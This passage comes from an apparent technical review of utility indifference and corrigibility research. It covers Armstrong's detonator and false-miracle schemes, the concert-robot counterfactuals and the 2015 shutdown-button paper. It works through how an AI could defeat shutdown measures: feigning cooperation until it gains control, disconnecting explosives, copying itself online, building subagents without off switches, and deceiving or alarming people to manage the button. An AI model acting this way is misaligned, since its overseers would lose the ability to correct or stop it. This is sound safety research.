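The fixed reward also requires more of the physical setup. In the earlier detonator example, disarming the explosives prevented the measurement, so the AI could change the probability of a 1. With c = 0, it would disarm the explosives, as it did with its original utility function. The designers could avoid this by making the measurement somewhere the AI can't reach, so that the measurement happens even if the AI disarms the explosives. Ignoring the detonator is then worth 0.99c + 0.01 × 100 and disarming the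 explosives is worth 0.99c + 0.01 × 80, so the AI leaves the detonator alone whatever the value of c.

If the designers can't protect the measurement, they have to go back to matching averages for each history, as Armstrong did in 2010. *Utility vs Probability* notes that designers can multiply utilities from outside, but need the AI's own probability estimates to match averages.

### False thermodynamic miracles

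In 2015 Armstrong extended effective disbelief so that an AI could act on almost any false assumption while its beliefs stayed true. He presented this as a puzzle in which an AI has to act as if an event is almost certain, when people correctly believe that it is almost impossible. The AI is much smarter than they are and knows everything they know, and it also has to react sensibly when the event doesn't happen.

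Armstrong's solution starts with a signal travelling down a wire inside a noisy gas. The signal almost always gets through, but there is a tiny chance that the random motion of the gas molecules will replace it with a random one. He calls this a thermodynamic miracle, and he assumes that the AI can't cause one or make one more likely.

Call the miracle M. The AI gets a constant utility, C, in every world where M doesn't happen at the chosen time and place. Where M does happen, it gets its ordinary utility, which averages u for a given action. It therefore maximises

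P(not M) × C + P(M) × u.

The AI can change only u, so it does whatever would be best if M were certain. This is Theorem 13 with the absence of a miracle as the event to ignore. C can be high or low, and P(M) can be as small as desired, provided it isn't zero.

The wire leads to a second AI, which turns on if it receives a particular code of 100 binary digits and erases itself if it receives anything else. People send the right code, and the first AI knows that it will almost certainly arrive. But the first AI's choices depend only on worlds where a miracle has replaced the code with 100 random binary digits. The chance that these match the code is 1 in 2^100, so the first AI acts as if the second will never turn on.

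Then the code arrives and the second AI turns on. The first AI can't completely rule out that a miracle erased the code and happened to write the same code again. Its actions now matter only if that happened, so it acts as if it did. This is the false miracle, since the signal actually went down the wire as usual.

It also starts to take the second AI into account, which it had no reason to do before. It still has preferences at this point because the arrival of the code doesn't prove that there was no miracle, whereas a fixed reward for the code's arrival would have left it with none. Nobody has had to calculate any averages to get this result.

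The AI has almost no reason to prepare for a change of course, even though it knows in advance that it will almost certainly have to make one. Nearly all the worlds in which the code arrives are worlds without a miracle, where preparing gains it nothing. Among the worlds with a miracle, the code arrives in only 1 out of 2^100. Preparations that lower its utility by 1 unit would have to raise it by about 2^100 units in that one case to be worthwhile.

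Armstrong warned that designers would need to consider how people would react to a real miracle, because the AI will think about this very carefully. For instance, if people would respond by sending the code again, the AI will plan for a second AI that turns on slightly late.

Armstrong also suggested a version without the gas. A program calculates the probability the AI gives each possible 100-digit sequence, then sends the one with the lowest probability, or the first in order if there is a tie. If the AI gave any sequence a lower probability than the others, the program would send that one and prove the AI wrong. The AI therefore has to give them all the same probability, while people know that the tie will make the program send 100 zeros. Armstrong thought the physical version was more secure, because an AI might evade the computational restrictions or fail to make its probabilities exactly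 equal. A commenter added that the scheme would fail if the AI gave any probability at all to the program breaking the rule.

### Acting on the worlds that are left

A commenter objected that an AI that finds strong evidence that no miracle occurred will still act on whatever possibilities remain in which one did. These may be very strange, such as a demon feeding the AI false observations, and the commenter feared that the AI's behaviour would become erratic. Armstrong accepted the concern but thought it could be solved once the principles were right. He also said that nobody was likely to build the system with an actual wire in a gas cloud.

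This doesn't really answer the objection, which applies to fixed rewards in general. An agent that sees a coin land heads may keep a tiny suspicion that it misread the coin. If the agent's reward is fixed when the coin lands heads, only that suspicion can affect its choices. An agent that should have no preferences left might then act as if its senses were wrong.

Another commenter imagined a device that slightly increases the AI's utility if a miracle happens and destroys the Earth if it doesn't. An agent that merely thought a miracle was very likely might refuse to use the device, in case it was wrong, but Armstrong's AI would use it. Theorem 13 still holds, because it compares the AI with an agent that gives the ignored outcome no chance at all, and that agent would use the device too. Complete disbelief can be dangerous because the people who build the AI will almost certainly live in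 a world without a miracle, and the AI has no reason to care what happens to them there. The 2010 correction has the same problem, because if the AI does something beforehand that makes the worlds with X = 1 much worse, the correction cancels the loss.

Other commenters were uneasy about the whole approach. One said that if people couldn't build an ordinary friendly AI without mistakes, they were even less likely to succeed with an elaborate scheme to trick one. Armstrong answered that the scheme involves no trick, because the AI knows everything about the setup and doesn't care. He thought the approach could provide extra control methods in case friendliness turned out to be very hard to achieve.

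Armstrong gave the example of an AI that cares only about worlds in which the explosives inside it never go off. The commenter objected that such an AI would try hard to stop anyone from pressing the button, and that designers would have trouble defining what counts as trying to avert an explosion. Armstrong replied that they wouldn't need to define this, because they could make the AI care only about worlds in which a particular wire in the detonator fails to pass on the signal. The AI would then have no need to protect itself from the button, though it might still interfere with the button for other reasons. This reply works if the failure of the wire is unriggable, but the commenter's objection applies again if the AI can cut the wire.

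Another suggestion was to replace the 100-digit code with a single bit that is almost always 1 but occasionally flips to 0 because of noise, and to apply the 2010 correction to it. The AI would act as if the bit would be 0 until it saw the result, then carry on with its ordinary goals. This would remove the need to imagine a miracle that changes nothing, but it would bring back the need for averages. Armstrong thought it would work but wasn't sure which version was better.

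## What an indifferent AI can still influence

Armstrong's correction makes an AI ignore the result of one measurement in one device. The AI's preferences about everything else stay the same, including people's other ways of stopping it, the condition of the device, and the behaviour of any machines it builds. Critics have found real gaps in the correction. Some have also claimed that an indifferent AI would arrange its own destruction, which is mostly a misunderstanding.

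### The other safeguards

In the detonator scenario, the explosives go off only if the person watching sees something alarming. In the 2010 LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that this person might have other ways to stop the AI, such as calling whoever runs the power plant. The AI isn't indifferent to losing electricity, so it still has a reason not to alarm anyone. The commenter expected it to appear completely cooperative until people had given it enough control to survive anything they tried.

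Suppose that if the AI defects openly, the observer presses the button and calls the power plant, and the call cuts the power half the time. The AI plans as if the explosives will fail, but a power cut still counts as 0, so open defection is worth about 0.5 × 100 = 50. If spending a year winning people's trust would give the AI a 90% chance of taking over, that plan would be worth 90. So the AI waits, and the explosives are useless because nobody has a reason to set them off until it is too late.

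Armstrong accepted that indifference might change little in such a case, but suggested that the AI might deal with the other safeguards first, which would give people time. One reply in *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher* similarly predicts that the AI would go after nuclear missiles, or hack the president, before dealing with the person by the explosives. This helps only if people notice what the AI is doing, and an AI that still had reason to avoid a power cut would try to hide it. The designers could make the AI ignore power cuts too by wiring the power supply to the same measurement, but they couldn't do this for whatever people might improvise in an emergency.

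The correction also removes a deterrent. An ordinary AI that can't disarm the explosives has a reason to behave well that an indifferent AI lacks, because misbehaviour might get it destroyed. A participant in the thread suggested adding a second set of explosives that the AI is not indifferent to, as separate from the first as possible. The second set would deter the AI, and the first would still be there if deterrence failed. But the AI would then have a reason to disarm the second set and hide its intentions from its controllers, which brings back the problem of the power plant.

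### Avoiding the measurement

Worlds in which X never happens keep their original utility. In the earlier detonator example, the AI ignored the explosives only because disarming them was risky, so disarming was worth 80, compared with 100 for ignoring them. If the AI could dismantle the device safely and use the parts for something worth 1, dismantling would be worth 101, and it would do that.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much can depend on such small amounts. In the paper's game, an AI works for a person and can take a safe action, worth 1 to the person, or a risky one, worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign in the AI's reward function, so that it sees a gain of 54 where the person would lose 50. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. The person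 therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from the rest of the game.

A shutdown button can fix this. Suppose an AI taking the risky action has to pass through a state in which it always obeys a shutdown order. The person tells the AI to take the safe action and shuts it down if it doesn't. A working AI earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

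Carey then adds a detour around the button and a simple form of indifference, in which shutting down gives the AI the same reward it would expect from carrying on after reaching the button. If the detour lowers the AI's reward by a trivial amount, the AI goes past the button and the shutdown order works. If it raises the reward by a trivial amount, the AI takes the detour, and no strategy gives the person a positive result on average. Carey considers a higher reward just as realistic as a lower one, because the AI might find another use for the button's physical or computing resources.

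Carey calls this a very naive version of indifference, but Armstrong's correction has the same gap. Carey also considers closing the gap by making shutdown worth as much as the AI could get by avoiding the button altogether, but he leaves the problem unsolved. An AI with exactly equal options has no best action, so its behaviour is undefined. If the person broke every tie, the AI would defer to the person whenever its actions could change the chance of a shutdown, and giving it any autonomy would have little point.

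Moving the measurement out of the AI's reach helped with fixed rewards, but it doesn't help much here. The AI can no longer prevent the measurement, but it can still pull out the wire connecting it to the explosives. If the wire is worth 1 as scrap, a history is worth 101 if the AI takes the wire and 100 if it doesn't, whichever way the measurement turns out. Although the AI has no reason to attack the explosives as a threat, it has no reason to treat them differently from anything else in the room.

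The AI might also end up out of the explosives' reach without trying to escape. When Armstrong explained that it would ignore only one device, a commenter answered that it might move its mainframe or the explosives, and would very likely upload itself to the internet to get more computing power.

### Repairs and preparations

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps with people's attempts to correct it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues under which a corrigible AI should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. An indifferent AI has no reason to do either. If the detonator's battery runs down, the AI gains nothing by replacing it, and doing so takes some effort.

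One possible remedy is to make the AI care about tampering itself. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to Thornley's theorems drop the assumption that an agent cares only about the results of tampering. A small penalty for touching the device would outweigh the value of the scrap wire. But the designers would then have to define tampering, the kind of problem Armstrong's measurement was supposed to avoid. The penalty also wouldn't make the AI replace the battery.

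The AI also makes no preparations for its own destruction. A commenter in the 2011 thread pointed out that people couldn't let the AI control an unstable nuclear reactor, because the button would become too dangerous to press. Suppose the AI could set up a procedure that lets people take over the reactor safely. Setting it up lowers utility by 1, and without it an explosion would lead to a meltdown that lowers utility by 1,000. An ordinary AI would set it up if the chance of an explosion were above 0.1%, but an indifferent AI wouldn't even at 99%, because the correction gives a meltdown the same average value as a failed explosion.

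The same problem arises with less dramatic technology. The commenter expected a successful AI to extend parts of itself into people's phones and cars. People would then have to choose between tolerating minor defections and switching off many things society depends on. Another participant thought the AI might start flying aircraft after it knew that people were about to blow it up. A third imagined it reassuring people by giving everyone a button that destroys it, although someone would be bound to press one. The reply to the worry about aircraft was that an untidy shutdown is still better than a takeover. That is true, but it supports using the method only as a last resort.

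The AI does prepare for a failed explosion, which can be a very odd situation. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference* describes a similar situation in which people try to change an AI's goals and fail, then try again, try to shut the AI down, and panic because something extremely unlikely has happened. An AI surrounded by explosives would plan for the same reactions. If people would respond to a failed explosion by cutting the power, the AI has a reason to secure a power supply beforehand, even though it knows that the explosives will almost certainly work.

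Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference, a variant Taylor proposed in 2016 that makes an AI prepare for shutdown. The AI has one goal for the case where people tell it to shut down and another for the case where they don't. It gives each case a fixed weight and looks for the plan that does best across both. With equal weights, the AI sets up the reactor procedure, because doing so lowers its utility by 1 in one case and prevents a loss of 1,000 in the other. It still gains nothing by influencing the instruction, because its actions can't change the weights.

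This is an improvement, but the designers must specify what the AI should do when it shuts down, whereas Armstrong's correction requires only the original utility function. Carey and Everitt also point out that a causally indifferent AI has no incentive to keep people properly informed. It won't mislead them to avoid a shutdown, but they may still lack the information they need to decide whether to ask for one.

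### Would the AI provoke its own destruction?

Several commenters objected that if being blown up is as good as succeeding, an AI that finds its task difficult might do better by taunting people into blowing it up. In one commenter's example, an AI gets 10 for curing cancer, and the commenter assumed that it also gets 10 if the explosives destroy it. It has an 80% chance of finding a cure and a 90% chance of frightening someone into pressing the button. Looking for a cure is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and provoking an explosion is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the AI pretends to be mad and dangerous.

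The calculation is correct for an AI that gets a fixed reward for its destruction. But the 2010 correction instead gives destruction the average value that the same history would have if the explosives failed. Armstrong answered by listing six kinds of world.

| Does anyone press the button? | Do the explosives work? | Could the AI cure cancer if left alone? | Original utility | Destruction fixed at 10 | 2010 correction |
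|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No | – | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Yes | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the last column, the AI gets 10 if it could have cured cancer and 0 if it couldn't, whatever happens with the button. As long as the button and the explosives don't affect whether a cure is possible, provoking an explosion is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as looking for a cure. The commenter accepted this explanation.

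That still leaves a tie, and other commenters thought an AI that broke ties at random would soon destroy itself. In practice, though, provoking people takes time and effort. If that lowered the chance of a cure from 80% to 79%, provoking them would be worth 7.9 rather than 8, so the AI would keep working on the cure. If people would respond to a failed explosion by cutting the power, provoking them would be worth even less.

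The AI will still accept destruction for a very small gain. In another example from the discussion, an AI can make 1,000 paperclips in a way that alarms people, or 999 in a way that doesn't. If it survives, it will make 2 more. With its original goal, it compares 1,000 with 999 + 2 = 1,001 and behaves well. With the correction, it counts the 2 extra paperclips even if the explosives destroy it, so it compares 1,002 with 1,001 and misbehaves. Armstrong added the option of removing the explosives first, at a 50% risk of losing one paperclip. That option is worth 1,001.5, which is less than 1,002, so the AI leaves the explosives in place and people blow it up.

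Designers want this in an AI that is turning against humanity, but a useful AI might get itself destroyed over a single paperclip. Someone could also bribe the AI to set off the detonator. A reply in *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher* mentions offering to donate a dollar if it does. An AI that values the donation has a reason to accept, because it gets the dollar's worth of utility whichever way the measurement turns out. When a reward is promised only if the explosives fail, the AI counts it in full even if they work, but it ignores a reward promised only if they work.

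### The lottery objection

Another objection from the 2010 discussion uses a lottery ticket. Suppose that not playing has a utility of 0, while playing has a 99% chance of a utility of −1 and a 1% chance of a utility of 99. The expected utility of playing is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99 = 0, so the AI has no reason to play.

Now suppose the AI plays and commits itself to dying if it loses. It survives only in the worlds where it wins, which are worth 99. The commenter argued that an AI indifferent to dying would also value the worlds where it dies at 99. The plan would then be worth 99 for certain, so an indifferent AI would do bizarre things to make its survival depend on good luck.

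The first reply was that, after losing, dying and surviving are both worth −1. A history with a losing ticket is different from a history with a winning one, so the correction never compares them. The commenter answered with a version in which the AI can't tell these histories apart. The AI builds another agent and tells it to play a lottery at 11 p.m. The agent tries to kill the AI if the ticket loses, and pays the AI at 1 a.m. if it wins. The AI observes nothing until midnight, when it learns whether anyone has tried to kill it.

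Armstrong's post grouped worlds together if no observation the AI could make before X would distinguish them. On that definition, all the lottery results seemed to fall into one class. The ticket has won in most of the worlds where nobody tries to kill the AI, so the correction seemed to make the attempt to kill it worth 99 too.

Armstrong answered that the AI is indifferent only to a particular quantum measurement, not to death or attempted murder in general. The hired agent can kill the AI in a way the AI ignores only by activating the detonator. If the ticket loses, the agent activates the detonator, which triggers the measurement. The AI almost certainly dies, but the ticket has lost whichever way the measurement turns out, so both results are worth −1. If the ticket wins, the measurement never happens and the AI gets its ordinary 99. The plan is therefore worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99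 = 0, no better than not playing.

The commenter agreed. The confusion had come partly from defining the classes by what the AI can observe and partly from not reading the informal parts of the post carefully enough. Indifference holds only between worlds with the same history up to X, and it does not apply to worlds where X never happens.

The plan would also fail if the measurement took place every night, because a quantum measurement is independent of the lottery. One in a hundred tickets would win whether X was 0 or 1. But the plan might work if X were a human decision. The AI could arrange for people to spare it only if the ticket won, and a correction based on the worlds where they spared it would then include the prize. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference* also uses a lottery to illustrate this problem, and warns that trying to make an AI indifferent to which goal people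 choose for it could lead to "infinite improbability drives".

### Self-modification, successors and subagents

An AI that can rewrite its own code might remove the correction. Armstrong treats the correction as a filter, F, that turns the original utility function u into v = F(u). Under v, the averages for X = 1 and X = 0 already match, so applying the filter again changes nothing, and F(v) = v. In the detonator example, both averages are 100, so a second correction would add 0. Any utility function that the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to X.

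Armstrong expected an AI with such a function to replace it only with another one that the filter leaves unchanged. An AI judges possible changes by its current goals, so if it gains nothing from the result of X, it gains nothing from a new version that tries to influence X. In the detonator example, the current version values disarming the explosives at 80 and ignoring them at 100, so it would prefer a new version that kept the correction to one with the original utility function, which would disarm them. The corrected function is also an ordinary utility function that stays the same over time, so an AI wouldn't need to remove it to make its goals consistent.

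He did not claim to have proved this, but wrote that it feels evident as long as the AI has no outside reason to drop the filter, such as another agent that has sworn to blow up AIs with indifferent utility functions. He added that the assumption isn't automatically true even without such a threat. The AI might also keep the filter but defeat its purpose by raising the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens. The filter doesn't affect those worlds, so a check that X = 0 and X = 1 have equal averages would still pass, but the AI would have a stronger reason to avoid the measurement.

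Armstrong suggested keeping the filter as a separate component, which would at least make it harder for an AI to remove the filter unnoticed. But he conceded that indifferent AIs have weaknesses that other AIs don't, so indifference might not last if many AIs were competing.

His argument is weaker for successors that run somewhere else. If a new AI operates far from the explosives, it will probably leave them alone whether or not it is indifferent to them, so its creator has no particular reason to include the filter, and has a reason to omit it if that saves a little effort. A participant in the 2011 thread thought the hard part would be getting the AI to extend the disabling mechanism to its successors and siblings. The reply was that an AI indifferent to being blown up should build its successors the same way, since it has no reason to want them to care about something it doesn't. This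 addresses the successors' goals, but the AI also has no reason to put explosives around the machines it builds.

Carey reaches a similar conclusion from his game. The detour around the button could represent an AI removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. So his version of indifference also fails to make an AI preserve its shutdown behaviour in subagents, which are agents it creates to do some of its work.

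Suppose an AI can build helpers with or without an off switch. Its work is worth 100 without the switches and 99 with them, because they take some effort to build. An indifferent AI plans as if nobody will tell it to shut down, so it leaves them out. When the instruction comes, the AI shuts down and its helpers carry on. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too, so by their definition this system has failed to shut down. Causal indifference can prevent this failure. With a penalty of 50 if anything keeps running after the instruction, leaving out the switches is worth 100 − 50 = 50 and including them is still worth 99, so the AI builds them.

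Carey and Everitt's proofs reflect this difference. Utility indifference guarantees obedience only if the AI can still obey after any plan that would be best if no instruction came. The proof for causal indifference requires only that some plan lets the AI obey. Both proofs also assume that if the AI has no interest in influencing the instruction, people will stay vigilant, meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse.

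*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about a design that combines a correction with a penalty term. It argues that the agent has an incentive to protect its whole reward function, including the part that applies after someone presses the stop button, and should therefore give its successors the same shutdown behaviour. It gives a formal proof that this incentive exists and a way for designers to make the incentive as strong as they like. The guarantee holds only if the agent's normal goal contains no explicit incentive related to the button, the agent is in a world where it can avoid the penalty, and the designers take some physical precautions. These conditions are substantial, because without them the agent could have a reason to tamper with the button, and the correction would not remove that reason.

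## Rewards that depend on an event without a motive to bring it about

Nobody needs the AI to do anything after an explosion, but most other events require a response. For example, a robot should stop when its owner presses the off button and start a new task when she assigns one. But if the robot's reward changes with the event, one outcome will usually be worth more to it than the other, so it has a reason to bring that outcome about. The designers need a reward that depends on the event but gives the robot nothing to gain from influencing it.

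### The concert robot

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example, a robot works at a concert venue that sells alcohol. At the door it decides who gets an "18 and over" wristband, and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are minors. A third of the customers who look adult are minors, and a third of those who look like minors are adults. The robot can give a customer a wristband, refuse one, or check the customer's ID. After the robot decides, there is a 1% chance that a member of staff will check the customer's ID and correct any mistake.

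The robot loses 1 if it checks an ID, because checks annoy customers, and it loses 1 if staff have to correct it. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

If the robot only worked at the door, it would decide who gets a wristband by how old they look. Giving a wristband to an adult-looking customer lowers its reward by 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300 on average, refusing one lowers it by 2/300, and checking the ID lowers it by 1. If the robot only worked at the bar, it would serve exactly the people with wristbands. Each reward works well alone, but a robot that maximises the sum of the two gives everyone a wristband.

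If it goes by looks, half the customers get wristbands and buy drinks, so its expected reward per customer is −1/300 + 1/2 = 149/300, or about 0.5. If it gives everyone a wristband, one customer in 200 is a minor whom the staff catch and the other 199 buy drinks, so its expected reward is 1/200 × (−1) + 199/200 × 1 = 99/100.

The designers wanted the bar reward to depend on the wristband, but the wristband is riggable, meaning the robot can change its probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke give three ways to remove the robot's motive to do this.

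### Rewarding what would have happened

The first method, the policy counterfactual, replaces the wristband with an event that the robot can't influence. The designers choose a default policy, such as always checking IDs, and the bar reward depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had followed that policy. Adults would have had one and minors wouldn't, so the reward in effect depends on the customer's age, which was fixed before the robot did anything.

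Serving a drink is now worth the probability that the customer is an adult minus the probability that the customer is a minor. For an adult-looking customer who still has a wristband, this is 200/299 − 99/299, or about 1/3, so the robot serves the drink. If staff have removed the wristband, the robot knows that the customer is a minor and refuses. Handing out extra wristbands no longer earns the robot anything at the bar, so at the door it decides who gets one by how old they look.

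The default policy doesn't have to be good. Checking every ID would reduce the robot's reward by 1 per customer, but the robot never actually does this. However, the designers need to be able to model where the default policy would have led from every possible starting point.

The larger drawback is that the real event no longer controls the robot. Suppose the event is someone pressing an off button, and the default policy is to sit still. Nobody would press the button if the robot sat still, so the robot is still rewarded for carrying on after someone actually presses the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this method is no use to people who want the actual event to decide what the robot does.

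### Counting only the customers whom staff check

Under the causal counterfactual, what the robot should do still depends on whether the customer really has a wristband. The designers look for two events that the robot can't influence, one that can happen only if the customer ends up with a wristband and one that can happen only if the customer doesn't. In the concert example, the first event is that staff check the customer and find a valid ID, and the second is that they check and find none. The robot's reward for serving a drink is 1 after the first event, -1 after the second, and 0 if nobody checked.

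At the door, the robot has no reason to hand out extra wristbands, because its bar reward depends only on customers whom staff check, and those customers get the right wristband whatever the robot decided. At the bar, a customer with a wristband might be a checked adult but can't be a checked minor, so serving them can only help. The reverse is true for customers without wristbands, so the robot serves exactly those who have one.

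This works because the robot can never rule out a check, since a check leaves no trace if the robot's decision was right. Armstrong and O'Rourke require at least one of the two events to remain possible after any history, because otherwise the robot would have no preferences left. They also require each event to be statistically independent of the reward that goes with it.

However, the robot's motive to serve drinks becomes very weak. When it has given an adult-looking customer a wristband and nobody has corrected it, the chance that staff checked an adult is 2/299, so serving a drink adds less than 0.007 to its expected reward. If pouring a drink also reduced its reward by 0.01, the robot would stop serving. The designers could compensate by scaling up the bar reward, since nothing the robot does at the door affects that reward.

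### Paying for the change of goal

With the third method, the robot pursues the door reward until the customer leaves the door, then switches to the bar reward. At the switch, it receives a corrective reward, which is a payment that cancels whatever it gains or loses from the change. If R is the old reward and R′ the new one, the payment is

C = (expected R if the robot kept its old goal) − (expected R′ from what it will actually do).

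Before the switch, the robot expects to receive R′ + C once its goal changes. C is the expected value of R minus the expected value of R′, so the R′ terms cancel, leaving only the expected value of R. The robot therefore plans as if its goal would never change. After the switch, it can no longer affect C, so it pursues R′.

C subtracts the reward that each customer will bring in at the bar, which is 1 for a customer with a wristband and 0 for one without. This leaves the robot with only its door reward, which is −1/300 per customer if it goes by looks and −1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband. The robot therefore goes by looks at the door, then serves whoever is wearing a wristband.

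Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the payment isn't stable, because deleting it wouldn't change the agent's expected reward. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times the value of the new goal, for some small ε, which leaves the agent with a small stake in its later work. They expect the agent to behave much as before.

How small ε has to be depends on the case. At the door, the robot now gets its door reward plus ε times its bar reward. Giving a wristband to a customer who looks like a minor adds 1/300 to its expected penalties and 297/300 to its expected bar reward. So it goes back to giving everyone a wristband once ε is above 1/297, or about 0.0034. If drinks were worth 1,000 each, ε would have to be 1,000 times smaller.

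| Method | What the designers need | At the door | At the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two rewards | Only the rewards | Gives everyone a wristband | Serves anyone with a wristband |
| Policy counterfactual | A default policy and a model of its results | Goes by looks | Serves anyone who is probably an adult |
| Causal counterfactual | Random checks that the robot can't influence or rule out | Goes by looks | Serves anyone with a wristband |
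| Corrective reward | Estimates of future reward under both goals | Goes by looks | Serves anyone with a wristband |

### Agents that learn their values

The corrective reward comes from a problem with agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent already has some values while it is learning, and these may give it a reason to avoid a question or to phrase it to get a convenient answer. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It considers the two equally likely to be right, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which is right.

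If the AI doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. These are worth 0.5 and 1.5 by its current values, for an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. Its mistake is judging later actions by its present values. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 if it judges each action by the values it will have after the answer.

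Even with this mistake corrected, the agent can still prefer to stay ignorant. Suppose it can predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5. Armstrong's remedy is to require that an agent be unable to change, on average, the probability it assigns to each set of values being right. If it knows that the answer will be "cake", it should already value cake.

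This rule still has a loophole. Suppose the agent can make either three of whichever is easier, cake or death, or one of the harder, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It plans to make three of the easier one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If someone tells it that the harder one is right, it will make only one, worth 1, so it would rather not be told. The rule doesn't prevent this, because on average cake and death each remain 50% likely to be right. The rule therefore has to hold given any fact the agent might learn, such as which option is easier. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent like that and thought the condition might be too strict to be useful, so he turned to indifference.

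### Switching from one utility function to another

Armstrong's indifferent agent starts with a utility function u and may receive a signal to change to another, v. The signal almost always gets through, but a random event has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. When the agent changes to v, it loses the expected value of v given that the signal got through and gains the expected value of u given that the signal was blocked.

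The post *Indifference utility functions* puts this into a single formula for a button. Let I be 1 if people press the button and the change goes through, and 0 otherwise. The AI maximises

(1 − I) × u + I × (v + C),

where C = E(u | pressed, no change) − E(v | pressed, change).

Suppose the concert manager has a button that switches the robot from selling drinks to clearing tables, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for each drink sold or table cleared. If he presses the button and the signal fails, the robot will sell another 40 drinks. If the signal gets through, it will clear 10 tables. Without compensation, the robot gets 30 less if the signal gets through, so it has a reason to keep the manager away from the button. Adding compensation of C = 40 − 10 = 30 when the signal gets through brings the robot's total to 10 + 30 = 40, the same as if the signal had failed. After the switch, C is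 fixed and each table still adds 1, so the robot clears tables.

Like the AI with the unstable reactor, though, the robot won't prepare for the change. If setting out trays beforehand let it clear 20 tables instead of 10, C would fall to 20 and its total would still be 40. It would even throw away all its trays to sell one more drink. If it then couldn't clear any tables, C would be 41 − 0 = 41, and its total would be 41. Armstrong says that indifference requires sacrificing later value for a tiny gain now in this way, but concedes that this may be undesirable.

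Armstrong proves that an agent with this correction maximises only u before the change and only v after it. He also shows that the agent won't hurry to finish its old work before the change. If the robot can sell 5 drinks now or 6 later, it waits, even though it knows it will be clearing tables by then and won't sell any. The proof assumes limits on how much utility the agent can produce, since otherwise the expectations in C might be infinite.

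### A button that shuts the agent down

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the same idea to a shutdown button. Armstrong was one of the four researchers. They wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
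5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In the paper's model, the agent acts once, people either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. A simple design uses the normal utility function if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The first two theorems show that the agent has a reason to prevent a press if the reward is too low and to cause one if it is too high.

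For instance, suppose the agent's normal work is worth 40 and there is a 50% chance that the shutdown button will be pressed. The agent could lower that chance to 10% by deceiving people, or raise it to 90% by alarming them, but either would reduce the value of its work to 39. If shutting down is worth s, leaving people alone is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5s. Deceiving them is worth 0.9 × 39 + 0.1s, which is better if s is below 37.75. Alarming them is worth 0.1 × 39 + 0.9s, which is better if s is above 40.25. The agent therefore prefers to leave people alone only if s is between these two figures, and the range shrinks towards 40 as manipulation takes less away from the value of its work.

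Soares and colleagues thought too high a reward for shutdown could be very dangerous, because an agent that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make people press it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), which defends building agents whose goal is to shut down, answers that an agent with access to its own button would press it. Thorstad drops the third requirement from his version of the problem, because it may be good for an AI to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Dropping it is reasonable if the AI encourages them by telling the truth, but his reason doesn't address an AI that does so by causing harm.

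To avoid guessing the right reward, the researchers added a correction to the shutdown utility. For each first action, the correction equals the expected normal utility if nobody presses the button minus the expected shutdown utility if somebody does. Whether or not somebody presses, the agent then expects the normal utility it would get if nobody did. It therefore won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press, but it still shuts down if somebody presses the button.

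This design fails the fourth requirement for the same reason that the robot throws away its trays. If the agent builds machinery that ignores shutdown commands, the expected shutdown utility falls, but the correction rises by the same amount. The researchers thought the problem would be hard to fix because indifference depends on this cancellation.

They also wrote that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, which seems too generous. In a paper from the same year, Armstrong proves that his agent is indifferent to actions that change only the value of its future goal, and he concedes in a footnote that the agent might not preserve the parts that let people update its values.

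### Managing the news

In the second failure, the agent itself uses the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can either watch the toss or build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button on tails.

If it watches, the button stays unpressed whichever way the coin lands, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10, and the correction makes the shutdown cases also worth 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the coin still lands tails half the time. The same reasoning would lead it to remove an arm that pressed the button on heads.

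Soares and colleagues call it "managing the news" when an agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. An agent that can't reach the button might commit to behaving destructively whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it.

Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the paper, described a more extreme case in 2014. The agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. If the button is not pressed, the ticket must have won, so the agent buys it no matter how poor the odds are. Fallenstein called this an infinite improbability drive because the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen.

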